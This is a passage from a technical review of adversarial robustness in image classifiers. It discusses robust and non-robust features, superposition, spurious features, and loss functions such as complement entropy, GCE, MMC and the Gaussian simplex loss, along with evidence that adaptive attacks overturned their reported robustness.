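Even with random labels, the new network can learn from a robust feature, a problem Gabriel Goh examined in a published comment. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain it with the cat-and-dog feature that equals 1 or −1. After random relabelling, the feature has no correlation with the new labels. The attack then shifts it by 0.1 towards the new label, which creates a small correlation that the network can use.

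A second version of the original experiment closes this loophole. It always moves the label to the next class in a fixed order, so every robust feature points to the class just before the new label. A network that learned from those features would do badly on normal images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 43.7% but stayed far above chance, and only 16.2% of the network's answers matched the shifted labels. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network instead, 5.8% of answers matched the true labels and 65.5% matched the shifted ones.

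The shifted labels also help with a weakness in the definitions. Goh pointed out that adding a useless, fragile feature to a robust, useful one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. An attack on this combined feature would flip only its useless part. A network trained on the shifted labels would then link the useful part to the wrong class and fail on normal images, but the networks in the experiment did not fail this way.

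### Adversarial examples that teach a network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain none of these useful but easily attacked features. He trained eleven networks on the same data and attacked one of them. He modified PGD to lower both the attacked network's loss on a wrong class and the other ten networks' average loss on the correct class, so that the perturbation would fool the first network but not the others.

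At a budget of 8/255, this attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time. Only 0.8% of the attacks transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with these perturbations, the new network correctly classified 2.5% of normal images. It gave the shifted label to 75.9%, so it had learned from the visible objects, not the perturbations.

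In his comparison run with ordinary PGD, the new network matched the true label on 23.7% of images and the shifted label on 40.4%, whereas Ilyas and colleagues found more matches with the true label. With a Euclidean budget, the figures were 33.2% for the true label and 27.3% for the shifted label. PGD perturbations contain useful features in all these runs, but how much a network learns from them depends on the attack and the training.

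Nakkiran also built a task whose data has no fragile direction. Each image is entirely white or entirely black, apart from small random changes to the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With the two colours coded as +1 and −1, a linear classifier can recognise the colour even if the attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including most of the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed almost every answer. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

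Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that correcting a network's errors will not remove its vulnerability while useful, non-robust features remain. Nakkiran's results are compatible with that. Together, the experiments imply that a loss that removes only useless features could stop attacks like Nakkiran's without reducing accuracy, but ordinary PGD could still exploit the useful ones.

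### Why removing useful features can lower clean accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which a classifier must lose some accuracy to become robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

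With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. The strong feature alone gives at most 95% accuracy, so a classifier needs the weak features to reach 99%.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the classifier that averages them is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is either 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only that sign is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

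No cleverer combination avoids the trade-off. Theorem 2.1 states that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

which is $19\delta$ for $p = 0.95$. With 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%, and with 96% it is at most 76%.

The attack makes the weak features follow the other class's distribution, so an attacked input whose strong feature is correct is indistinguishable from a clean input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Whenever the classifier gets the attacked input right, it gets the matching clean one wrong. These clean inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with a 1% error rate can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It can therefore classify at most a fifth of the matching attacked inputs correctly. Those make up 95% of attacked inputs, so they add at most 19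 percentage points to its accuracy under attack.

Dropping the weak features lowers accuracy because they supply information that the strong one lacks. If $p = 1$, the strong feature would be sufficient, and the classifier could drop all the others without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues give another example, in which ordinary training produces a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists. Measurements are needed to determine which of the two examples real images resemble.

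Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, measured how useful non-robust features are in five sets of small medical images. They repeated the relabelling experiment with random target classes and a budget of 4/255. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, a network trained on the relabelled images reached 59.24% balanced accuracy (the average over classes), compared with 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays for pneumonia it reached 81.62%, compared with 50%. Random targets allow robust features to leak in, so the PathMNIST figure may overstate the accuracy possible from non-robust features alone.

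Mouton and colleagues also trained networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. Balanced accuracy on clean images fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST, which contains retinal scans. The five robust networks scored between 57% and 74% under AutoAttack, while the ordinary ones scored almost zero.

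The comparison reversed when Mouton and colleagues altered the test images with blur, noise, compression and similar changes. Across these corruptions, the ordinary PathMNIST network averaged 24.89% and the robust one 45.78%. On OctMNIST the averages were 27.72% and 60.90%. Robust training was better on four of the five sets, with pneumonia as the exception. The extra accuracy from non-robust features therefore mostly disappeared once the images no longer resembled the training data. All the corruptions were artificial, and they did not train any network to handle them. Such training might have narrowed the gap.

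### Features that a network can lose for free

The two-class task can also show how useless features reduce robustness. Suppose a classifier adds the strong feature to 10,000 features of pure noise, each with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a weight of 0.002. On clean inputs the noise terms mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.2, so it almost never overturns a strong feature of 1 or −1, and clean accuracy stays at 95%. But an attacker who changes every feature by 0.06 in the harmful direction shifts the classifier's total by 1.26, and robust accuracy falls to about 9%. Setting the noise weights to zero restores robust accuracy to 95% without changing clean accuracy.

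Networks can acquire weights like these by chance, since noise often correlates slightly with the labels in a finite training set. In a theory that they call feature purification, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, describe a way for fragile weights to arise even with unlimited data. Their proof makes the following assumptions:

- Each image is $x = Mz + \xi$, a combination of patterns from a fixed dictionary $M$ plus noise $\xi$. In the main case, the patterns are at right angles to one another and there are as many of them as there are input dimensions $d$.
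- Each image contains only a few patterns. The coefficients in $z$ are independent, positive or negative with equal probability, and nearly all zero. The number of non-zero ones is of order $k$, with $k \le d^{0.499}$. For $d = 10{,}000$ that is about 99.
- The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the coefficients, and all the weights have a similar size.
- The network has two layers with ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero, and gradient descent trains it from random starting weights.

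Each step of gradient descent moves a neuron's weights in a direction that correlates with the label on average over the training set. The neuron learns real patterns this way, but it also accumulates a small contribution spread over all the patterns, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. This mixture hardly affects clean images, because each contains so few patterns.

For example, a mixture of length 1 can have a weight of size 0.01 on each of 10,000 patterns. A clean image of length 1 typically changes the neuron's input by about 0.01 through this mixture. A perturbation of length 0.1 that points along the mixture adds a little of every pattern and changes the input by 0.1, which is ten times the effect with a tenth of the length.

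Under these assumptions, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a network trained on clean images classifies them almost perfectly but has almost no accuracy under small attacks. Collecting more data, training for longer or penalising large weights does not help. Adversarial training then removes the dense mixtures and leaves the rest of each neuron's weights largely unchanged. The purified network is almost perfectly accurate even against the worst perturbation of the same size. A linear classifier cannot achieve this on the same data because it cannot set small signals to zero.

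The mixture is useful by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. In the simplest case, where all the label's weights are equal in size, it points in the direction that separates the two classes, so after rescaling it predicts the label well. The network can discard it without losing accuracy because the purified features already determine the label. In the Tsipras model, by contrast, no other features could replace the weak ones. The effect of removing a feature on accuracy therefore depends on whether the remaining features can replace it, which can't be determined from the feature's correlation with the label.

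As Allen-Zhu and Li expected, when they trained AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, most neurons' weights pointed in nearly the same direction before and after adversarial training, and in a very different direction from their random starting values. Before adversarial training, the ResNet-34 had a clean accuracy above 80% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Adversarial training raised its robust accuracy to above 42% but lowered its clean accuracy, which stayed above 65%. If adversarial training removed only redundant mixtures, clean accuracy should have stayed about the same, so on real photographs it probably also weakens features that the network needs.

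### Many features in the same neurons

Allen-Zhu and Li's patterns do not overlap, so gradient descent alone causes their mixtures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes overlap as another cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activities. These directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others.

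On normal images, few features are active at once, and the interference between them is small enough for the network to suppress. An attacker can activate many features slightly so that their interference adds up. For example, if a target feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 others, activating each of those by 0.1 raises the target by 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition and, with some exceptions, made the reconstructions easier to disrupt. In one exception, features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, which temporarily reduced the vulnerability. Adversarial training reduced superposition, lowering the number of features per hidden unit.

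The evidence from a real network is weaker because nobody can count its features directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of active features. Reconstruction should be harder when a network has more superposition, and it was easier for ResNet-18 networks that had more adversarial training. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated about 126 autoencoder features on average. Images attacked with PGD activated about 351, but those attacked with FGSM activated only 128. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in the ResNet-18, and they accept that adversarial examples may have other causes.

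If they are right, a more robust network can store fewer features, because it has less superposition. The best features to give up would then be those the classifier does not need, because they take up room and interfere with the others. This is still a conjecture for losses that target useless features, because the experiments changed robustness only through adversarial training.

### Spurious features

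A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data, but not because of what the class is. The standard example is Waterbirds, a bird image dataset in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. The background is a useful feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition as long as the test images follow the same pattern. It can also be robust, because small pixel changes do not turn a water background into a land one. Removing non-robust features therefore does not protect a network against spurious ones, and may make it depend on them more.

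Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain why with a linear model that predicts a number from core features, which determine the answer, and spurious ones, which only correlate with them. For weights $\theta$, they show that the average squared error under attack is

$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2,$$

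where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the error without an attack, $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$. The attacker's contribution is the budget $\epsilon$ times a measure of the size of the weights, which depends on how the budget limits the perturbation.

Suppose a linear model can put a weight of 1 on one core feature or a weight of 0.25 on each of four features, three of them spurious. If the attack is limited by the perturbation's Euclidean length, the attacker's maximum effect on the output is proportional to the Euclidean length of the weights, which spreading reduces from 1 to 0.5. If the limit is on the sum of all changes, the maximum effect is proportional to the largest weight, which falls from 1 to 0.25. Adversarial training favors using the spurious features in both cases, because the attacker has to divide a limited perturbation among more features.

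With the usual separate limit on each pixel, the attack's maximum effect depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 whether or not the weight is spread out. Spreading the weight therefore helps only if the spurious features vary on a larger scale than the core ones. A smaller weight is then enough, and the attacker's budget is small compared with the spurious features.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained networks on five image benchmarks. These networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did, and the effect was stronger with Euclidean budgets than with per-pixel budgets, consistent with the model. They also found that a spurious correlation can improve accuracy under attack if it still holds in the test images. High robust accuracy on a standard test set may therefore depend partly on backgrounds.

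*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) later qualified the result for per-pixel budgets. Wang, Pan and Wang found that training with per-pixel perturbations can reduce reliance on a spurious feature if that feature correlates only moderately with the label, or if it correlates strongly but the core feature separates the classes more easily. They analyzed linear classifiers and used artificial data in their experiments, so their results show that adversarial training need not increase reliance on spurious features, but they do not overturn the measurements on real networks.

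Spurious and non-robust features also overlap. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025), networks trained on adversarial perturbations with wrong labels, much as in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, relied heavily on the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Some of such networks' accuracy on normal test images may therefore come from features that would fail in a new setting.

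*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) finds that a variant of adversarial training that also uses inputs altered to make the network more confident shifts attention towards backgrounds more than the standard method does. Suppressing every background feature also did harm, because the background misleads the network for some classes but helps it recognise others.

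## 2019–2020: losses that even out wrong-class scores or fix class centres

In 2019, after reverse cross-entropy, researchers designed losses with a more ambitious aim. They wanted the network to classify attacked images correctly without a detector, and they wanted to avoid the drawbacks of adversarial training. Some of these losses even out the probabilities of the wrong classes, much as reverse cross-entropy does. Others fix in advance where the images of each class should land in the network's last hidden layer.

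### Complement objective training

Cross-entropy looks at only one number in the network's output, the probability of the correct class. If a network gives a picture of a cat a 70% probability of being a cat, the loss is 0.357 however the other 30% is divided. Dog and bird might get 0.15 each, or dog might get 0.29 and bird 0.01. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Complement Objective Training*, proposed a second training objective that uses this neglected information. They call the wrong classes the complement, and measure how evenly the network spreads probability over them. With $K$ classes and correct class $y$, the complement entropy of an image is

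$$C = -\sum_{j \neq y} q_j \log q_j, \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_y}.$$

Complement entropy has nearly the same formula as non-ME, the measure that Pang and colleagues used to detect attacks. Non-ME leaves out the predicted class because the correct class is unknown during detection, while complement entropy leaves out the correct class, which the label supplies during training. The two are equal whenever the network predicts the correct class. In the example, the even split has a complement entropy of 0.693, the maximum for three classes, and the uneven split has 0.146.

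Complement entropy cannot train a classifier alone, because it does not depend on how much probability the correct class receives. Chen and colleagues therefore update the weights twice in each training step, first to lower cross-entropy and then to raise complement entropy, which they divide by $K-1$ to keep the two objectives on a similar scale. The second update makes training take about 1.6 times as long.

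The method was mainly meant to improve accuracy on clean images, and it did so slightly. On CIFAR-10, the error of a ResNet-110 fell from 7.56% to an average of 6.99% over five runs, while that of a WideResNet fell only from 4.40% to 4.34%. On ImageNet, the error of a ResNet-50 fell from 24.7% to 24.4%.

Chen and colleagues also attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM at a budget of 0.1. The ResNet-110's error under attack fell from 62.23% with ordinary training to 52.72% with the complement objective, and four other networks improved by 4 to 10 points. However, the attack on the networks trained with the complement objective followed the sum of two gradients, one from each objective. Chen and colleagues suggest that the second gradient may counteract the first, which might partly explain the improvement. If so, the attack was less effective, and the networks may not have become any harder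 to fool.

Their transfer test supports this reading. In all five cases, adversarial examples made on the ordinary networks caused more errors in the new networks than the white-box attack did, for example 54.96% against 52.72% for the ResNet-110. According to the checks that Carlini and colleagues published in the same year, an attacker with full access should do better than one without it, so the white-box figures understate the networks' weakness. When the transferred examples came from a ten-step attack, the advantage over ordinary training shrank to between 0.8 and 3.6 points. The paper claims robustness only against single-step attacks and leaves stronger ones to future work.

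### Guided complement entropy

Largely the same group took up that work. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019) suspected that the two alternating updates competed with each other, and they replaced them with a single loss. For one image, guided complement entropy (GCE) is

$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = p_y^{\alpha} \cdot \frac{1}{\log(K-1)} \sum_{j \neq y} q_j \log q_j.$$

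The paper prints a minus sign in front of the loss, but the range it gives requires the sign used here. The part after the dot is complement entropy, negated and rescaled. It is −1 when the wrong classes have equal shares of the leftover probability, and 0 when one of them has all of it. Chen and colleagues call the part before the dot the guiding factor. It is small when the network gives the correct class a low probability and approaches 1 as that probability rises, so evenness among the wrong classes counts for more as the network gets better at the task.

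If the classifier assigns the picture of a cat a probability of 0.7 for cat, and $\alpha = 1/3$, the guiding factor is 0.888. With dog and bird at 0.15 each, the rescaled entropy is 1 and GCE is −0.89. With dog at 0.29 and bird at 0.01, the rescaled entropy is 0.21 and GCE is −0.19. Cross-entropy is 0.357 in both cases.

The guiding factor removes a flat region in the earlier objective. Complement entropy is at its maximum whenever dog and bird have equal probabilities, whether the network gives cat, the correct class, a probability of 0.7 or 0.1. An optimiser that follows it can settle at any of these points, including ones where the answer is wrong. At the same points GCE equals $-p_y^{\alpha}$, which is −0.46 when the probability of cat is 0.1, −0.89 at 0.7 and −1 at 1, so minimising GCE moves the network towards the correct answer.

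When the exponent $\alpha$ is 1, the slope of the loss is constant. Smaller values make the loss drop steeply at first and then flatten out. If $\alpha$ is too small, the loss is already low before the network classifies the input correctly. For example, suppose the correct class is "cat" and the network gives it a probability of 0.30, with 0.35 for each of the other two classes. The classifier would not answer "cat", yet with $\alpha = 1/10$ the loss is already −0.89. With $\alpha = 1/3$ it is −0.67, so raising the probability of "cat" can still lower the loss by more.

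Like reverse cross-entropy, GCE keeps evening out the wrong-class scores after the network classifies the input correctly. With logits of 4 for cat, −1.5 for dog and −0.5 for bird, its gradients for dog and bird at $\alpha = 1/3$ are about −0.28 and 0.28, far larger in magnitude than those of cross-entropy. It also shares reverse cross-entropy's limitation of not constraining the common level of the wrong-class outputs.

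### How GCE did under attack

Chen and colleagues describe GCE as "adversarial defense for free", but whether it preserves accuracy on clean images depends on $\alpha$. With ordinary cross-entropy, their ResNet-56 had an error of 7.99% on CIFAR-10. GCE lowered this to 7.18% at $\alpha = 1/3$ and 6.91% at $\alpha = 1/5$, but raised it to 9.18% at $\alpha = 1/2$. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, $\alpha = 1/2$ raised the error from 31.9% to 40.59%, while the smaller values did about as well as cross-entropy or slightly better.

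The improvement on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to a weak baseline. In the reverse cross-entropy experiments, a ResNet-56 trained with ordinary cross-entropy had an error of 6.49%, lower than that of any GCE network. The training recipes differed, so this does not show that GCE is worse than cross-entropy, but it leaves little reason to think that GCE is better on clean images. With a well-chosen $\alpha$, GCE seems to reduce accuracy on clean images little or not at all.

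The same network gave very different results depending on the attack. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for GCE at $\alpha = 1/3$. The first four attacks have a budget of 0.04, or about 10 on the 0–255 scale. MIM, the momentum iterative method, is a version of BIM that carries over part of each step's direction into the next.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Complement objective | GCE |
|---|---|---|---|
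| FGSM, 1 step | 14.76% | 33.62% | 41.22% |
| BIM, 10 steps | 0.25% | 7.49% | 19.59% |
| MIM, 40 steps | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.44% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.0% | not reported | 5.91% |
| JSMA, up to 7% of pixels | 1.09% | 8.25% | 18.72% |
| Carlini-Wagner, no fixed budget | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

GCE comes first in every row, but how much it helps varies from row to row. Whether an image has an adversarial example within a budget of 0.04 depends on the network and the image, not on the attack used. An accuracy of 5.91% under PGD means that such examples exist for at least 94% of the test images (counting the few that the network misclassifies anyway). FGSM had the same budget and left 41.22% of the images correctly classified, so it missed an existing adversarial example for at least 35% of the test set. The gain under FGSM therefore mostly reflects how often FGSM fails on this kind of network. Carlini-Wagner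 has no cap on the size of the change, so its 0.8% isn't comparable with the other figures, but it does show that an attacker with more freedom nearly always succeeds.

Larger budgets make the problem clearer. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.2 (a change of up to 51 per pixel on the 0–255 scale), PGD reduced accuracy to 1.66%, but MIM left it at 12.69%, hardly lower than the 13.1% it had reached at 0.12. On MNIST, raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered accuracy under PGD from 9.55% to 2.22%, but under BIM only from 34.49% to 33.45%. Carlini-Wagner failed on about a quarter of the MNIST images, although an attack with no size limit should always succeed. The plateaus under MIM and BIM and the Carlini-Wagner failures are known signs of gradient masking.

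GCE can misdirect an attack that tries to increase it. Chen and colleagues define FGSM by the gradient of the training loss. If they applied that definition to the GCE networks, an attacker could raise the loss on the picture of a cat from −0.89 to −0.19 by only shifting probability from bird to dog. The network would still give cat a probability of 0.7. Such steps use up the attacker's budget without bringing the network closer to a wrong answer.

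GCE alone was much less effective than adversarial training, and combining the two added little. Under 40 steps of PGD at 0.04, an adversarially trained network with ordinary cross-entropy was 41.50% accurate, seven times the figure for GCE alone. When Chen and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with GCE in the outer part of adversarial training, accuracy rose to 41.57%, a gain of seven images out of 10,000. At a budget of 0.08 it rose from 12.93% to 13.16%, and on MNIST at 0.3 from 83.67% to 83.85%. Differences this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs. If GCE removed vulnerable features that adversarial training leaves in place, the combination should have done noticeably better than adversarial training alone.

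As evidence about the features themselves, the paper includes two-dimensional maps of the hidden layer, in which the classes form more distinct clusters after GCE training. The maps show only where clean images land, but an attack depends on how far a small change to the pixels can move an image.

### Fixed centres in place of softmax

Reverse cross-entropy and GCE both keep the softmax function. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that softmax itself is the problem. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, or MMC loss, assigns each class a fixed point and trains the network to put every image of the class there. If $h(x)$ is the list of numbers that the last hidden layer produces for image $x$, and $\mu_y$ is the centre of its class, the loss is

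$$\ell_{\text{MMC}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert h(x) - \mu_y \rVert^2.$$

To classify a new image, the system picks the class with the nearest centre.

The centres all have the same length, 10 in the experiments, and point in directions as far apart as possible. Two centres are the ends of a line segment, three are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. For $K$ centres of length $c$, the squared length of their sum is $Kc^2$ plus $K(K-1)$ times the average inner product between two different centres. A squared length cannot be negative, so the average inner product, and therefore the largest, is at least $-c^2/(K-1)$. The best arrangement makes every inner product equal to this value. With ten classes and a length of 10, any two centres are then 14.9 apart, at an angle of 96 degrees.

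An example with three classes shows how the MMC loss differs from softmax cross-entropy. The cat centre is at (1, 0), and the dog and bird centres are at (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose a network represents a picture of a cat by (1, 0). The MMC loss is then zero, and the picture has no further effect on training. A softmax classifier that scores classes by inner products with the same centres gives cat a probability of 0.69, so the cross-entropy is 0.37. Moving the representation to (3, 0) lowers the cross-entropy to 0.02 but raises the MMC loss to 2. Moving it farther out in the same direction lowers the cross-entropy further.

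Pang and colleagues conclude that softmax training scatters the images of a class over a large region. They connect this with a 2018 finding by Schmidt and colleagues that learning a robust classifier can require far more training data than learning an ordinary one. Because collecting more images is expensive, Pang and colleagues tried to pack the existing ones closer together, hoping to give each image enough neighbours for robust learning. In a ten-dimensional space, for example, halving every image's distance from its class centre makes the occupied volume about a thousand times smaller.

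This loss works on its own only if the centres are fixed. An earlier method, centre loss, also penalises squared distance but lets the centres move during training. If centre loss is used without cross-entropy, the network can make it zero by mapping every image and every centre to the same point.

MMC's results on CIFAR-10 looked much better than GCE's. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-32 at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacks on the MMC networks used the MMC loss instead of cross-entropy, so Pang and colleagues call them adaptive.

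| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Softmax with the same fixed centres | 92.4% | 16.5% | 9.7% |
| MMC loss, random centres | 92.3% | 29.2% | 18.4% |
| MMC loss, best centres | 92.7% | 36.0% | 24.8% |
| Adversarial training, cross-entropy | 83.7% | 49.7% | 47.8% |

In the middle rows, random centres with squared distance did better than ideal centres with softmax, so squared distance makes more difference than the placement of the centres. Clean accuracy barely changed, and training took little extra time. Pang and colleagues also ran PGD for 100 and 200 steps and found no further drop in accuracy. Under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients by trying random changes, accuracy was 57% at first and 37% when the attack used 64 times as many samples per step.

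They had done more testing than most, with white-box attacks, black-box attacks, random restarts and an attack objective suited to the new loss. The table still calls for caution, because increasing the attack from 10 to 50 steps lowered the MMC network's accuracy by more than 11 points but the adversarially trained network's by only two. Adversarial examples for the MMC network were evidently hard to find with standard attacks, but that does not mean there were none.

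### The 2020 re-evaluation

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the MMC loss independently and reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to under 0.5% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The published figure of 24.8% had therefore come almost entirely from the limits of the attacks used to measure it. They got past all thirteen defences in their study, including the MMC loss, which they chose to represent the many proposals that replace softmax cross-entropy.

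The published version of the original paper reports attacks that use the new loss and describes them as adaptive, so Tramèr and colleagues are too harsh on it when they write that the original paper had no analysis of adaptive attacks. But the reported attacks were not strong enough, which shows that an attack described as adaptive can still be too weak to test a defence. Their first lesson is that whenever a defence changes the training loss, evaluators should study the attack's loss just as carefully.

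A new training loss changes the score that standard attacks try to increase, and increasing that score may not change the classifier's answer. In the three-class example, moving the cat's features from (1, 0) to (4, 0) raises the MMC loss from 0 to 4.5, but the nearest centre is still the cat's. An attacker who only maximises the distance from the correct centre can therefore raise the loss without causing a misclassification.

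This makes it hard to compare two losses by running the same attack on both. The attack may be less effective against the new loss, so a difference in accuracy could partly reflect a weaker attack rather than a real gain in robustness. The same doubt applies to the MMC loss combined with adversarial training. Pang and colleagues reported that adding the loss raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 47.8% to 53.5% in one version of adversarial training, and from 53.9% to 55.0% in another, but they used the attacks that had overstated the robustness of the loss alone.

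The result also bears on whether a loss can remove the features that attackers use. The MMC loss penalises any difference between clean images of the same class in the last hidden layer, which is a much stricter constraint than GCE's, yet the network remained almost completely vulnerable. A plausible explanation is that the loss is computed only on clean training images. It can discourage a feature that varies among images of the same class, but it doesn't penalise one that stays inactive on all of them, even if a small perturbation can activate it. The dense mixtures in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory behave this way. Adversarial training does penalise such features because it trains on the images that activate them.

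### Gaussian targets on a simplex

Work on fixed class positions continued after the re-evaluation. *Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss for accurate, adversarially robust deep classifier training* (Ali, Migliorati and colleagues, 2023) gives each class a target distribution instead of a target point. The network has one output per class. For images of class $i$, it is trained to produce normally distributed outputs, with a mean of 70 for output $i$, a mean of 0 for every other output, and a variance of 1 for each. The class means are the corners of a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle or tetrahedron in any number of dimensions, so they are all equally far apart.

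The loss compares this target with the images in each training batch. If $m_i$ is the average output for the batch's images of class $i$, $S_i$ is their covariance matrix (which records how much the outputs vary and vary together), and $e_i$ is the list with a 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, the main term is

$$L_i = -\log \det S_i - K + \operatorname{tr} S_i + \lVert m_i - 70\,e_i \rVert^2.$$

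Up to a constant factor, this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. A second term, weighted 0.2, matches the kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. Without this term, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.97% to 79.33%.

This loss sets the level of the false outputs, which GCE left free, but does not require them to be constant. For a single output with the right mean, the main term is 0 at a variance of 1, 0.64 at a variance of 0.25 and 1.61 at a variance of 4. Training therefore pushes the false outputs to vary by about 1 around zero, which is small compared with the true output of 70. The MMC loss instead pushes the variation within a class towards zero.

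Ali and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 reached 82.97% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images with their loss and 78.59% with cross-entropy. Both figures are low compared with the 94.5% that a closely related network reached with cross-entropy in the complement objective experiments, so the four-point gain may be due more to the training set-up than to the loss. With a larger network, Shake-Shake-96, the gain was much smaller, from 95.78% to 96.19%. Training with the loss took about 2% longer.

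The robustness claims are far larger. Ali and colleagues report about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, without adversarial training, at budgets of 0.04 and above. They define the budget relative to the image's brightest pixel, so for a bright image 0.04 is about 10 on the 0–255 scale. The most robust model on the RobustBench leaderboard in Bunzel's 2026 survey reached 75.28% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8 on the same scale. If Ali and colleagues' figure is right, a change of loss that adds 2% to training time did better against a larger perturbation than years of work on adversarial training.

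The tests were too weak to establish that. Ali and colleagues used FGSM, DeepFool, JSMA, SPSA, and five-step versions of PGD and a targeted gradient attack. They report no results for AutoAttack. The MMC loss had looked most robust to PGD at ten steps, twice as many as they used. SPSA is useful because it does not need the network's gradients, and under its strongest setting the new loss kept 56.89% accuracy at a budget of 0.02, compared with 20.39% for cross-entropy. But SPSA still works by trying to increase a score, and the MMC loss had also looked strong against it.

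The simplex loss depends on the averages and variances of a whole batch, and Ali and colleagues simulate an attacker who raises the loss over 100 images at once. With cross-entropy, this is the same as attacking each image separately. But if they attacked their own networks using the simplex loss, the gradient for each image also depended on the other images in the batch, and may not have pointed in the best direction for changing the network's answer for that image.

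The comparison with adversarial training is also doubtful. Ali and colleagues state that their loss outperforms it, but their adversarial training used only single-step FGSM examples during 100 extra epochs. In their DeepFool test on Shake-Shake-96, the average perturbation needed to fool the cross-entropy network, relative to the size of the image, fell from 0.27 before adversarial training to 0.06 after it. The training failed because it made the network easier to fool, so outperforming it is weak evidence of robustness.

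## 2020–2023: penalties on the information kept by hidden layers

The losses of 2019 set targets for a network's outputs or for the position of each class in its last hidden layer. Another line of work instead limits how much information about the input a hidden layer can keep. A layer that keeps only what it needs to predict the label may discard the small pixel patterns that attackers exploit. This approach comes from the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999.

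### Measuring what a layer keeps

The bottleneck uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a hidden representation $Z$ and a label $Y$, it is

$$I(Z;Y) = \sum_{z,y} p(z,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(z,y)}{p(z)\,p(y)}.$$

In a dataset of four equally likely pictures (a black cat, a white cat, a black dog and a white dog), the label is the species. If a hidden layer records only the species, the pairs (cat, cat) and (dog, dog) each occur with probability 1/2, whereas they would occur with probability 1/4 if layer and label were independent. Each pair contributes $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 2 = \frac{1}{2}$ bit, so the mutual information between layer and label is 1 bit. If the layer records only the colour, each combination of colour and species occurs with probability 1/4, as it would under independence, so the mutual information is zero.

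Now compare a layer that records only the species with one that records both species and colour. Both have 1 bit about the label, but the first has 1 bit about the picture $X$ and the second has 2. The bottleneck objective is to maximise

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of each bit kept. At $\beta = 0.1$ the first layer scores 0.9 and the second 0.8, so the objective favours forgetting the colour.

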